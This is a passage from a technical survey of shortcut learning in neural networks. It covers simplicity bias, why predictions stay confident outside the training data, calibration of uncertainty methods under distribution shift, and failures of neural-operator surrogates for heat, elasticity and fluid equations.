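The theorem assumes a linear classifier and an easy task, in which the intended features determine the label and have the same distribution in training and testing. It also assumes that the cue has its own input, takes two values in training, and is independent of the intended features among cases with the same label. The cue doesn't have to be simpler than the intended features, because both can have straight boundaries.

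The other reason is a statistical skew in how often each combination occurs. At the start of training, all cases have about the same influence, so the more common cases, where the cue matches the label, increase the cue's weight. The exceptions later reduce it, but only slowly, because the gradients of the loss have become small by then. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that, in easy tasks without a geometric skew, the cue's contribution relative to that of the intended features shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. At that rate, the relative contribution at 1,000 units of time would not halve until about 1,000,000 units.

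To isolate the effect of how often a cue appears with a label, researchers started with image sets in which the two had no link. They then copied the pictures with one cue–label pairing until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Copying adds no new points, so it doesn't change the geometry of the data. A fully connected network trained on the altered digit set and a residual network trained on the altered photograph set both relied more on the cue than networks trained on the balanced sets.

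Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, look at how noise helps a classifier deal with the exceptions. Each case in their data has 300 inputs:

x = (B·z, y, 298 random numbers)

In one experiment, a linear model was trained on 1,000 cases. One input was the label itself, so the model could have predicted every label from that input alone. Another input was a cue that matched the label 90% of the time and was scaled up by a factor of 10. The model reached 100% accuracy in training but less than 40% on test data where the cue matched the label only 10% of the time.

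A calculation with one exception among the 1,000 cases shows how this can happen. Using the perfect feature alone takes a weight of 1. A weight of 0.15 on the cue gives the 999 ordinary cases a margin of 1.5 and the exception a margin of −1.5. The exception's 298 random numbers have a combined norm of about 17, so noise weights that follow the same pattern, with a norm of only 0.145, raise its margin to about 1. The other cases have unrelated noise, so these weights typically change their margins by only about 0.145. Using the cue for the ordinary cases and in effect memorising the exception therefore takes a total weight norm of about 0.2, much less than the 1 needed to use the perfect feature.

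Puli and colleagues prove that a maximum-margin classifier relies more on the cue than on the perfect feature if the training set and B are both large enough, exceptions make up less than a tenth of the set, and there are enough noise inputs per exception. This can happen even with fewer weights than training cases, so having too many weights isn't the only cause. They also prove that a linear model with fewer inputs than training cases must use only the perfect feature if it gives every case the same margin. They therefore propose losses that rise again once a margin passes a set value.

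Ordinary squared error on labels of +1 and −1 also has this property, since it penalises a margin of 3 as well as a margin of −1. The large-margin account therefore applies mainly to classifiers. A surrogate trained to predict temperatures has to match a specific number in each case, so the smallest-norm account fits it better.

### Larger models and longer training

A larger network can represent more complex rules, but the experiments don't suggest that size alone makes it learn them. Shah and colleagues found that networks with 2,000 hidden units relied entirely on the linear feature, even with 249 complex features available. Hermann and colleagues found that depth made the bias worse. Wu and colleagues trained six architectures on images with the altered pixels. On unaltered images, the small LeNet-5 then scored 22%, while the much larger WideResNet-28-10 scored 13%. *Navigating Shortcuts,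 Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that extra capacity can also make it easier to memorise exceptions.

The image networks in these tests are small compared with current models, so the tests don't show what happens at much larger scales. Li and colleagues say that scaling up hasn't solved the problem and mention large language models that use shortcuts specific to their datasets.

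Longer training reduced reliance on the shortcut in some experiments but not in others. Puli and colleagues' linear model still did worse than guessing after 50,000 passes through the data, and longer training didn't restore the curved boundary in the crescent experiment. But Li and colleagues (2026) trained networks on coloured digits and found that colour dominated early in training, while the digit's shape became dominant later. Adding random noise to the images increased the shortcut bias, and using smaller batches, which make each training step more random, reduced it.

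Li and colleagues also have a theory for the effect of batch size. In it, training on the full dataset at every step mainly improves the part of the network that uses the cue, while training on small batches mainly improves the part that uses the intended feature. Their theorems assume that these two parts have already formed and don't share weights, a strong assumption for an ordinary network. The experiment is better evidence than the theory, though it only shows that smaller batches helped on one simple dataset.

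The results may be mixed because the datasets differ in how much error remains after the network learns the cue. If the cue classifies every training case correctly, as in the two-weight example, there is little left to learn from. Exceptions that the network can't easily memorise keep producing a training signal for the intended feature.

### When the easier rule is the intended one

The same biases help when the easier feature is the one the designers want. If the task had been to read the digits in the pictures of digits and vehicles, networks that relied only on the digit would have worked as intended, even when a truck replaced the car. Pezeshki and colleagues argue that starvation can also protect against overfitting, because it keeps a network from learning weaker features.

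The launcher that ties a cart's speed to its mass (v = 2m) is similar. When a linear model has to report v from the inputs m and v, the intended input, v, has the larger values. Gradient descent from zero gives weights of 0.4 for mass and 0.8 for speed, so 80% of each training prediction comes from the intended input. For a cart with m = 2 and v = 1, the model predicts a speed of 1.6, which is 60% too high but much closer than the 4 it would get from doubling the mass.

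## Why predictions stay confident outside the training data

When a cue changes, a rule that depends on it fails, and the user gets no warning. The simplest reason for the missing warning is that an ordinary regression network has no output for uncertainty. A surrogate for the heated plate returns 1,024 temperatures, and they look equally definite whether the plate resembles the training plates or has a much finer grain. Latent dynamics models, which compress a simulation into a few numbers and predict how those numbers change over time, can have the same problem. *Structure-preserving variational neural fields* (Prakash and Klasky, 2026) criticizes most of these models for returning only a single best estimate, which makes their predictions overconfident outside the training data.

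The average error from an i.i.d. test applies only to plates from the training distribution, but an engineer may use it for other plates when a prediction comes without an error estimate.

Several methods compute a separate uncertainty for each input, but they often fail to prevent overconfidence outside the training data, partly because of how networks behave there.

### Straight lines beyond the data

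A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs max(0, w·x + b), where w and b are its weights and offset. If the input moves away from the origin in a fixed direction v, so that x = tv, then w·x + b equals t(w·v) + b, which changes sign at most once as t grows. Beyond the last of these sign changes, every unit in the first layer either outputs zero or is a linear function of t. The same argument applies to each later layer in turn, so a ReLU network eventually becomes linear in every direction, whatever its training data.

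"Eventually" could mean very far away. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, show that it usually means close to the data. They prove that, for x₀ = tv and any step h > 0,

f(x₀ + hv) − f(x₀) → βh as t → ∞

where the slope β depends on the direction and the training data. The average slope over the step comes within ε of β once t is on the order of 1/ε. The theorem covers networks with two layers and squared error in an idealised setting, where the network is infinitely wide and gradient descent takes infinitely small steps. But Xu and colleagues also tested ordinary networks of various depths and widths. Straight lines fitted the predictions outside the training range almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.99.

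For example, suppose a laboratory measures the kinetic energy of 2 kg carts at speeds up to 6 m/s. The true energy in joules is v², so at 6 m/s it is 36 and rising by 12 per m/s. A network that continues with this slope beyond the data predicts 84 at 10 m/s, where the true energy is 100, and 204 at 20 m/s, where the true energy is 400.

Linear extrapolation works when the intended rule is linear and the training data cover enough directions. Xu and colleagues prove that, in the same idealised setting, a network learns a linear rule everywhere if it has enough training data and the data surround the origin. They use this condition to explain part of the harm from spurious correlations. If camels appear only in deserts, for example, the training data lack some combinations of features. The launcher that fixes v = 2m is an extreme case, because all its runs lie in a single direction.

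The pattern changes when a network includes layer normalisation, a common component that rescales the values inside a layer to a standard mean and spread. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that one such layer keeps a network's output within a fixed bound, however far the input is from the training data. The proof applies to the output of infinitely wide, fully trained networks, averaged over random starting weights. In experiments with simple curves, the outputs of networks with the layer soon levelled off outside the training data.

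A bounded output can still be badly wrong. If the cart network's output levelled off at 36, its error at 10 m/s would be 64, four times the error of the straight line.

### Why softmax confidence approaches 1

A classifier computes a score fₖ for each class k and usually turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

pₖ = e^(fₖ) / Σ e^(fᵣ)

The sum runs over all classes r, and the confidence is the largest of the probabilities. With two classes, the confidence is 1 / (1 + e^(−g)), where g is the gap between their scores. Far from the data, both scores are linear along any ray, so the gap is linear too.

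Suppose the gap is zero at the start of the ray and grows by 0.5 per unit of distance. The last column of the table shows the result of dividing the scores by 2 before the softmax, an example of temperature scaling. This common correction for overconfidence divides all scores by a constant chosen on held-out data.

| Distance | Score gap | Confidence | Confidence with scores halved |
|---|---|---|---|
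| 2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.993 |

Halving the scores only doubles the distance at which the classifier reaches 99.3% confidence. No constant can fix this, because the gap keeps growing.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that for almost any input x, the network's confidence in some class approaches 1 as x is multiplied by larger and larger numbers. The exceptions are directions in which the two leading classes stay tied. The result applies to piecewise linear networks, which include most convolutional and residual networks with ReLUs. It also requires that no two classes have scores with identical slopes in the same linear region, a condition that practically every trained network meets.

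Confidence far from the training data depends on how a network computes its scores as well as on the softmax function. Hein and colleagues also analyse radial basis function networks, which build their scores from terms that shrink with distance from the training points. Far from the data, all the scores approach zero, so softmax gives each of K classes a probability of about 1/K.

The theorem also requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values have a fixed range. Hein and colleagues therefore measured how far they had to scale up images of random noise before a classifier reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. After they forced the scaled pixels back into that range, nearly all of these images still got a confidence above 95%.

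Without any scaling, the photograph classifier had an average confidence of 95% on its own test images, 83% on smoothed noise and 80% on pictures of house numbers. Neither noise nor house numbers belong to any of its ten classes, so 10% would have been appropriate. Training the network to give low confidence on noise, including noise altered to provoke high confidence, reduced its average confidence to 10% on noise and 26% on house numbers. The training helped less on photographs of other kinds of objects, which look more like the training photographs, and average confidence on them was still 76%.

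### When networks become more cautious

The drop from 95% to about 80% fits a more hopeful finding by Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023). *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* examined networks with high-dimensional inputs such as images and text. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions tended to move towards the constant answer that would minimise the training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For a classifier, this answer gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training data, which is usually cautious. The tendency appeared across eight datasets and three loss functions, though adversarial inputs were an exception.

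Kang and colleagues attribute the effect to signals weakening inside the network. Each layer responds strongly to the patterns that training inputs produce. Unusual inputs match those patterns less well, so their signals shrink from layer to layer, and the constant offsets in the later layers determine most of the output.

This is consistent with the theorem by Hein and colleagues, which applies to inputs multiplied until their signals are enormous. A blurred or rotated photograph keeps ordinary pixel values, and its signals can shrink. The theorem is therefore less relevant to most photographs than to physical quantities such as pressure, which may be ten times larger in use than in training.

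For an ordinary regression network trained with squared error, the best constant prediction is the average of the training outputs. A surrogate model that falls back on this constant returns an average temperature field, and nothing in that field shows that the model has stopped using the input. A shift towards a constant prediction is a useful warning only when the constant expresses uncertainty.

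### What a learned variance measures

One way to get an error band from a regression network is to give it two outputs, a prediction μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). Training treats each result y as a draw from a bell curve with this mean and variance, and minimises the average of

½ ln σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x))

A larger variance reduces the penalty for a given error but increases the first term of the loss. For a group of cases with similar inputs, the best variance is their average squared error. The second output, the variance, therefore estimates how widely the training results scatter around the predictions. The loss includes no cases far from the training data, so the network's variance there is an extrapolation.

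In *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks*, Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg (2019) trained a network on points along a noisy wave between x = 0 and x = 10. Inside this range, the predicted mean followed the wave almost perfectly, but the predicted variance was too small. Outside the range, the mean became inaccurate, yet the variance didn't increase.

Aleatoric uncertainty is scatter from unmeasured influences, and it remains no matter how many cases researchers collect. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limits, including uncertainty about which of several rules is correct, and more data of the right kind would reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty is the main danger outside the training data, but a learned variance mainly captures scatter.

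Data from a deterministic solver make the mismatch worse. The solver adds no noise, so the scatter comes only from the network's own fitting errors, which a large network can make tiny on the training cases. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) lists overfitting of the variance among the main problems with this method in large networks. In the launcher example, 2m³ fits every run exactly, so a network that learned this formula could keep lowering its loss by shrinking the predicted variance. For a new cart with m = 2 and v = 1, it could then predict an energy of 16 with a very narrow band, although the true energy is 1.

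A learned variance can grow on inputs unlike the training data. Kang and colleagues saw it rise as images became more distorted, because the best constant answer for this loss is a wide bell curve. Designers can also force the variance to grow. Detlefsen and colleagues made it approach a preset value as the distance from representative training points increased, and *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training* (2022) proposes training on artificial inputs outside the data. Both methods depend on an input being recognisably far from the training cases.

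### Dropout and Bayesian methods around one solution

Estimating epistemic uncertainty requires comparing different rules that fit the data. Monte Carlo dropout is an attempt to do this with a single trained network. The network makes many predictions for the same input, each with a different random selection of units switched off. The spread of the predictions serves as the uncertainty estimate.

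The earlier linear model, with the intended rule y = x₁ and the cue x₂ = 3x₁, shows how this can go wrong. If both training and prediction drop each input 10% of the time and scale up the rest to compensate, minimising the expected squared error gives weights of about 0.47 on x₁ and 0.16 on x₂.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | True value | Prediction without dropout | Error | Dropout spread (standard deviation) |
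|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3), as in training | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| (1, 0), cue missing | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.16 |

When the cue disappears, the error becomes ten times as large, but the reported uncertainty falls by almost a third. It falls because dropout measures how much the prediction changes when inputs are switched off, and switching off a cue that is already zero changes nothing. Real networks usually apply dropout to hidden units and behave less simply, but the spread in their predictions still comes from variations on one set of trained weights.

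Bayesian methods start from a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before training, and update it with the data to get a posterior. In principle, the posterior includes every rule that fits. Suppose both weights have a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and there are 100 training cases with x₁ = 1 or −1 and an assumed noise level of 0.1. The data determine w₁ + 3w₂ very precisely but don't constrain the weights along the null direction (3, −1), where changing them affects no training prediction. For the input (1, 0), the exact posterior gives 0.1 ± 0.95, and the true value of 1 is within one standard deviation.

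Exact calculation is too expensive for large networks, so researchers use approximations. The mean-field approximation gives each weight its own bell curve, independent of the others. This removes the possibility that w₁ could rise while w₂ falls to compensate. If w₁ varied by itself, the training predictions would suffer, so the method has to keep its curve narrow. The variance of w₁ becomes

1 / (1 + 100/0.1²) = 1/10,001

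and the standard deviation is about 0.01. The prediction for (1, 0) is now 0.1 ± 0.01, with an error 90 times as large as the stated uncertainty. The prior and the data are the same as before, so the approximation alone causes the overconfidence.

*On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong and Burt, 2019) proves a related limit for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. In some simple cases, neither the mean-field approximation nor Monte Carlo dropout can give much more uncertainty in a gap between two groups of training points than at the groups themselves. The paper's experiments suggest that exact Bayesian inference doesn't have this problem.

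*Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) describes the mean-field version of the theorem, in which the variance between two points can't exceed the sum of the variances at those points. If the standard deviation is 0.01 at each end, it can be at most about 0.014 in the middle, however wide the gap is. The theorem holds only under important conditions and doesn't extend to deeper networks. Mean-field networks with three hidden layers became more uncertain in a gap, though less than a slower and more accurate method did. Foong and Burt also prove that deep networks can represent flexible uncertainties in principle, but they found similar failures in practice.

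An ordinary test can miss these failures. According to *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019), the mean-field method did well on a standard set of regression problems but could fail catastrophically when the test cases came from a gap in the training data.

A large network's posterior can also have several separate peaks, or modes. *Using Uncertainty Quantification to Characterize and Improve Out-of-Domain Learning for PDEs* (Mouli, Maddix and colleagues, 2024) points out that a bell-curve approximation covers only one of them. Sets of weights drawn from around the same peak tend to give very similar predictions, so averaging over many of them adds little information about the predictions at other peaks.

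### What ensembles can and can't reveal

An ensemble is a set of models trained separately, usually from different random starting weights, whose disagreement is used to estimate uncertainty. Separately trained models are more likely to learn different rules than variations of a single trained model are. Mouli and colleagues found that ensembles worked better than methods that need less compute when neural operators were used outside their training range.

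They also examined ten neural operators trained on a heat equation and found that the models had quite different weights and intermediate outputs. When inputs were similar to the training data, the last layer of each model turned these intermediate outputs into nearly the same prediction. The models' predictions differed on other inputs because training had never forced them to agree there.

How much the models disagree depends on how differently they started and how much of that difference survives training. In the two-input example, gradient descent never changes the weights along the null direction. A model that starts at zero ends with weights of (0.1, 0.3). If another model starts 0.01 further along the null direction, it ends at

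(0.1, 0.3) + 0.01 · (3, −1)/√10 ≈ (0.1095, 0.2968)

Both models predict 1 for the training case (1, 3). For (1, 0), they predict 0.1 and 0.1095. These predictions differ by about 0.0095, but each is off by about 0.9. Adding hundreds of models with starting points between these two wouldn't widen the range of predictions.

If the starting weights differed by 1 instead of 0.01, the predictions would differ by 0.95, even with the same training data. The spread of predictions in this example therefore measures how widely the designers scattered the starting weights. Similarly, in the very wide networks that Ziomek and colleagues analyse, the trained network's output is its random initial output plus a correction based on the training data, so some of the initial randomness can survive at inputs that the data don't constrain.

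An ensemble reveals a failure only where its members extrapolate differently. The simplicity bias described earlier leads many networks to rely on the same cue, so they make roughly the same mistake when that cue changes. Members can also make similar errors without relying on the same cue. For the 2 kg carts, members with slopes between 11.8 and 12.2 at the edge of the data would predict between 83.2 and 84.8 at 10 m/s. Their predictions would be within 2 units of each other, but all would be at least 15 units too low.

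Prakash and Klasky likewise warn that disagreement between models doesn't measure how far an input is from the training data. They prefer Gaussian processes, which use an explicit measure of similarity between inputs. If a new input is similar to many training inputs, the uncertainty is small, and otherwise it stays near a preset level. But comparing many training cases takes a lot of computation, and the uncertainty depends on the choice of similarity measure. For instance, changing a single pixel barely affects a measure that compares whole images, even if a classifier relies on that pixel.

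### How the two kinds of shift affect confidence

In a support gap, the training data determine neither the prediction nor its confidence. The confidence depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the uncertainty method. It may be far too high, as with the scaled noise images, or reasonable, as with many of the distorted images that Kang and colleagues used. A reasonable confidence there comes from a lucky choice of method, since the training data provide no evidence for it.

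Under a correlation shift, the classifier's confidence is based on a correlation in the training data that has since changed. Suppose a cue matches the label in 95% of the training cases, and a classifier relies entirely on that cue, so its confidence is 95%. It is perfectly calibrated on an i.i.d. test. If the cue later matches the label only half the time, the classifier's accuracy falls to 50%, but its confidence stays at 95% because the cue itself looks the same.

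The pneumonia classifier that recognised hospitals from a metal token could fail this way. If a hospital with few pneumonia cases started using the same token as a hospital with many, the token would still be clear in every scan. Better image quality might even make the classifier more confident.

Detecting a correlation shift may therefore require new labels, or a second model that uses different features.

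### Recent measurements of calibration under shift

The usual measure of calibration for classifiers is the expected calibration error (ECE). It groups predictions by confidence and computes

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b of the n predictions are in group b. An ECE of 0.05 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 5 percentage points on average. The measure doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, and it depends somewhat on how researchers choose the groups.

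*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) cites a 2019 finding by Ovadia and colleagues that corrections fitted after training were inadequate under distribution shift, while ensembles did better. It also notes that the main studies focus on cases where the inputs change but the link between inputs and answers still holds. These studies are therefore better evidence about unfamiliar images than about cues whose meaning has changed.

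Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three older image models with three newer ones on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and on 97 shifted versions of it. The older models became more overconfident as the shift increased. The newer ones were underconfident on unshifted photographs, and their expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, fell under shift. On newly collected photographs, it fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while the older models' ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051.

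Much of this improvement comes from two errors cancelling out rather than from better estimates of uncertainty. The newer models started out underconfident, and shift raised their confidence relative to accuracy, though by less than in older models. Temperature scaling removed the initial underconfidence, so it no longer offset the effect of shift. It reduced the ECE of one newer model, ConvNeXt, from 0.094 to 0.016 on ordinary photographs, but increased the ECE of another, EVA, by 0.034 on the most heavily corrupted photographs. Tuning confidence on i.i.d. data can therefore worsen calibration in the cases that matter most.

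Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with more realistic changes, such as different hospital scanners, tissue stains and locations. Ensembles of three models were better calibrated under shift than single models. Models fine-tuned from foundation models, which are already trained on very large image collections, were better calibrated than models trained from scratch. Ensembles of these fine-tuned models gave the best results overall.

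For single models, including a few pictures of unrelated textures when fitting the correction also improved calibration under shift, but often worsened it on ordinary test data. The reason is fairly clear for temperature scaling, which has only one constant and so can't lower confidence on unfamiliar images without also lowering it on familiar ones. For ensembles, adding the textures often made calibration worse even under shift.

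Training methods have also partly improved language models' confidence estimates on unfamiliar tasks. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) presents a method that had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than most alternatives at every level of image corruption, and kept a fine-tuned language model's confidence useful on unfamiliar question sets. *CALIBER* (2026) trains language models to state their confidence before and after reasoning about mathematics problems. Their calibration also improved on unfamiliar general science and trivia questions, though their stated confidence still didn't fully match their accuracy.

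## Learned simulators of fluids, heat, weather and climate

Learned simulators are a good test of these ideas, because a conventional solver can compute the correct answer for inputs far outside the training data. Researchers have documented many large failures this way. Most show only that the model lacked relevant training data, but a few also give some evidence of which rule it had learned.

### Neural operators outside their training range

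The Fourier neural operator (FNO) is a popular neural operator. Each of its main layers splits a field into waves of different lengths, multiplies the longest waves by learned weights, and adds them up again. Because each wave spans the whole field, this step carries information between distant points. The layer also applies a learned linear formula at every grid point separately. Mouli and colleagues trained FNOs on small batches of cases to minimise the relative error

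(1/N) Σ ‖ûᵢ − uᵢ‖² / ‖uᵢ‖²

where ûᵢ is the predicted solution for case i and uᵢ the correct one. They used N = 400 cases for each equation.

The easiest problem was the heat equation, ∂u/∂t = k ∂²u/∂x², for a rod whose ends stay at zero and whose starting temperatures follow one full sine wave. The exact solution is e^(−kt) sin x, so the wave keeps its shape and shrinks at a rate set by the diffusivity k. By time 1, its height has fallen to 0.37 if k = 1 and to 0.007 if k = 5. The network received k, copied to every grid point, and was trained to predict the temperatures for k between 1 and 5. In the hardest test, k was between 7 and 8, and the mean squared error was several hundred times as large as in the training range.

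Mouli and colleagues compared four ways of estimating the uncertainty of these predictions. For k between 7 and 8, a Gaussian approximation to the posterior over the last layer's weights, a learned variance and Monte Carlo dropout all gave narrow bands that didn't contain the correct solution. The band from the fourth method, an ensemble of ten FNOs, did contain it.

To compare the methods, they used a score that measures whether the bands are widest where the errors are largest:

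score = (τσ̄ − ē) / (e_max − ē)

Here σ̄ is the average stated standard deviation, ē the average error and e_max the largest error. The factor τ scales all the bands equally so that they cover 95% of the errors. The score is 0 if the bands are exactly proportional to the errors, and close to 1 or higher if they are unrelated. For the heat equation, Mouli and colleagues report scores of about 0.05 for the ensemble and 0.8 for the other methods.

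They repeated the comparison on two harder equations. The porous medium equation has a diffusivity of u^m, and a larger m produces sharper fronts. In the Stefan problem, which has a sharp moving front, the material conducts only where u is at least u*, and a smaller u* makes the front move faster. The table gives the scores for the largest shift in each equation. Its last row shows an alternative to the ensemble that takes less compute, described below.

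| Method | Heat, k = 1–5 (as in training) | Heat, k = 7–8 | Porous medium, m = 5–6 (training: 2–3) | Stefan, u* = 0.5–0.55 (training: 0.6–0.65) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, last layer | 0.13 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Learned variance | 0.18 | 1.70 | 1.52 | 0.99 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.16 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| DiverseNO | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.24 |

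The ensemble's lead was much smaller on the Stefan problem than on the heat equation. Another test used a front moving at speeds of 2.5 to 3, after training on speeds of 1 to 2. The ensemble scored 0.45 on this test, no better than the learned variance's 0.42.

Because τ rescales the bands, making every band ten times narrower would also leave the score unchanged. A separate calibration error, which does depend on width, rose from 0.13 to 0.37 for the ensemble when k moved from the training range to 7–8. For k between 5 and 6, dropout had a lower calibration error than the ensemble, 0.25 against 0.37. The ensemble was therefore good at locating errors, but its bands weren't reliably the right width. In the large heat shift, its average prediction was only slightly more accurate than the bell-curve method's, with a mean squared error of 0.00011 against 0.00012.

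The ensemble locates errors better because its members extrapolate differently. For example, one member relied mostly on the longest waves, while another used all the available wavelengths.

All of these are support gaps, because the test ranges don't overlap with the training ranges. Nobody isolated a shortcut cue. In an illustration of the Stefan problem, with training values of 0.6 to 0.7 and test values of 0.5 to 0.55, the bell-curve method predicted a large false oscillation whose position changed with the random seed. A shared shortcut would probably have put the error in the same place each time. The changing position suggests that the prediction depended on the starting weights because the training data didn't constrain it.

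### A cheaper ensemble and a conservation correction

Running ten networks uses up part of the time that a surrogate is supposed to save. Mouli and colleagues therefore designed DiverseNO, a single FNO with ten output heads that share all the earlier layers. Training requires every head to fit the data and rewards the heads for having different weights, by adding this term to the loss:

− (2λ / (M(M − 1))) Σ ‖θₘ − θₖ‖²

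where M is the number of heads, θₘ and θₖ are the weights of two heads, and the sum runs over all pairs. The constant λ controls the strength of the reward.

Choosing λ to minimize error on held-out data from the training range would set it to zero, because diversity doesn't help there. Mouli and colleagues instead chose the largest λ that kept this error within 10% of the best value. They call the 10% arbitrary, but some arbitrary choice is unavoidable because i.i.d. data don't show how much the heads should disagree outside the training range.

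DiverseNO's scores were 2 to 70 times better than those of the three methods that need little computation, and similar to the ensemble's. When DiverseNO and the ensemble used the same amount of computation, DiverseNO's mean squared error on a moderate porous-medium shift was 49% to 80% lower. Without the diversity term, its uncertainty estimates were much worse than the ensemble's.

They then used the uncertainty estimates to correct the predictions. In each of the three equations, the total of u over the domain has a known value at every moment, but the networks violated this outside their training range. The correction finds the smallest change that restores the total, and it changes uncertain points more than certain ones. If the total is a plain sum that should equal b, the corrected value at point i is

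μᵢ − σᵢ² (Σμⱼ − b) / Σσⱼ²

where μᵢ is the prediction and σᵢ² its stated variance.

Suppose a network predicts 2, 5 and 3 at three points, with variances of 1, 8 and 1, and the total should be 9. The correction removes the excess of 1 in proportion to the variances, which gives 1.9, 4.2 and 2.9. If the true values are 2, 4 and 3, the total squared error falls from 1 to 0.06. But if the true values are 1, 5 and 3, the largest variance was at a point the network had predicted correctly, and the squared error rises from 1 to 1.46 even though the total is now right.

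The correction helped in some experiments and hurt in others. It reduced DiverseNO's mean squared error on the heat equation by a factor of 1.4. For the learned variance, it increased the mean squared error by 1,300% in the small porous-medium shift and by 31% in the small Stefan shift. Mouli and colleagues attribute the increases to poorly calibrated uncertainty estimates. In the Stefan case the method's score was 0.97, meaning its uncertainty bands were nearly unrelated to its errors. In the porous-medium case the score was a fairly good 0.26, so badly placed bands may not fully explain the increase there. In the Stefan problem, the bell-curve method predicted a false dip near x = 0.9 but was most uncertain around x = 0.4, so the correction changed an accurate part of the prediction.

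Even with good uncertainty estimates, the correction left errors high on the largest porous-medium and Stefan shifts, as did every other method. A single total rules out very few wrong answers. In the heat problem, for example, A sin x has a total of zero for any height A, so the correction can't detect when the network makes the wave shrink at the wrong rate.

The ensemble's good scores are consistent with the July 2026 caution by Prakash and Klasky that disagreement between models doesn't measure distance from the training data. The caution is a remark in a literature survey, not an experimental result, and they recommend reporting a separate, physically meaningful distance. Mouli and colleagues computed their score within one test range at a time, so a good score shows that the ensemble ranked the errors within that range, but not that an engineer could set a threshold that separates familiar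 inputs from unfamiliar ones. The distance is obvious for a single number such as k, but for a whole conductivity field someone has to decide which differences matter.

### When the material is stiffer or conducts better

*From Theory to Application* tests neural operators on inputs that vary across a plate, which is closer to ordinary engineering. One problem asks for temperatures from a diffusivity field. The other two ask how a material deforms, given its stiffness at every point, first with a linear law and then with a nonlinear one (hyperelasticity). The input fields have the form

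m = α e^w + β

where w is a random field that varies around zero. The two shifts change only α and β. For the temperature problem, training used α = 1 and β = 0, the first shift raised β to 1, and the second also raised α to 2. For the other two problems, training used α = 100 and β = 1,000. The first shift raised β to 1,500, and the second kept β at 1,000 but raised α to 1,000.

The table gives the range of average relative errors across three types of neural operator.

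| Problem | Same distribution as training | First shift | Second shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.6–1.3% | 14–34% | 136–203% |
| Linear elasticity | 0.01–0.03% | 18–25% | 66–96% |
| Hyperelasticity | 0.01–0.03% | 13–14% | 53–69% |

In the second temperature shift, all three networks had errors above 100%, which is the error of a model that returns zero everywhere. The i.i.d. errors also didn't predict which network would be most accurate under shift. On linear elasticity, the FNO was slightly more accurate than DeepONet, another neural operator, in the training distribution, but less accurate in both shifts.

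The diffusivity where w is zero is 1 in training, 2 in the first shift and 3 in the second. If the heat source is unchanged and the edges stay at zero, tripling the diffusivity everywhere divides all the temperatures by three. A network that did not respond to the increase would predict temperatures three times the correct values, an error of 200%. In the first shift, the same mistake would give an error of 100%. This rough calculation suggests that the networks may have adjusted to much of the change in the first shift, but in the second their errors came close to those of a network that hadn't adjusted at all.

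The same calculation for linear elasticity gives 45% for the first shift and 82% for the second, and the measured errors follow a similar pattern. The network may be using the pattern of stiff and soft patches but ignoring the overall stiffness, which would work well in training because the overall stiffness hardly varies there. The experiments are evidence of a support gap, but this heuristic is only a plausible explanation for it, because the calculation treats the material as uniform and the second shift also makes the patches more extreme. A test that multiplied each training field by a constant would isolate the effect of overall stiffness.

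These errors matter most when a computer searches for a good design, because the search may try fields that look nothing like the training fields. *From Theory to Application* describes a search for the diffusivity field that minimises a quantity called compliance. When the search used neural operators, the resulting designs had errors of about 80%. Correcting each prediction with the PDE reduced the error to below 6%.

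### Networks that learn their solver's errors

A gap in the training data's coverage is easier to spot than a flaw shared by the training data and every test case. Most simulation data come from solvers that replace derivatives with differences between neighbouring grid points, which introduces a small, systematic truncation error. Mohan, Chattopadhyay and Miller (2024) argue in *What You See is Not What You Get* that networks learn this error along with the physics. The error is the clearest candidate for a true shortcut cue among learned simulators, although it is in the training outputs and not in a separate input feature. A test set from the same solver contains the same error, so testing on it can't reveal whether a network has learned the error.

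They studied neural PDE models, in which a conventional solver computes the known terms of an equation and a network supplies a missing one. Their first example is Burgers' equation, a simple model of a fluid whose fast parts catch up with its slow parts:

∂φ/∂t + φ ∂φ/∂x = ν ∂²φ/∂x²

Here φ is the speed and ν the viscosity, which smooths out differences in speed. The network had to learn the viscosity term on the right. The training data came from a solver that approximates the slope ∂φ/∂x by comparing each grid point with the one behind it. A Taylor expansion gives the error of this approximation:

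(φᵢ − φᵢ₋₁) / δx = ∂φ/∂x − (δx/2) ∂²φ/∂x² + …

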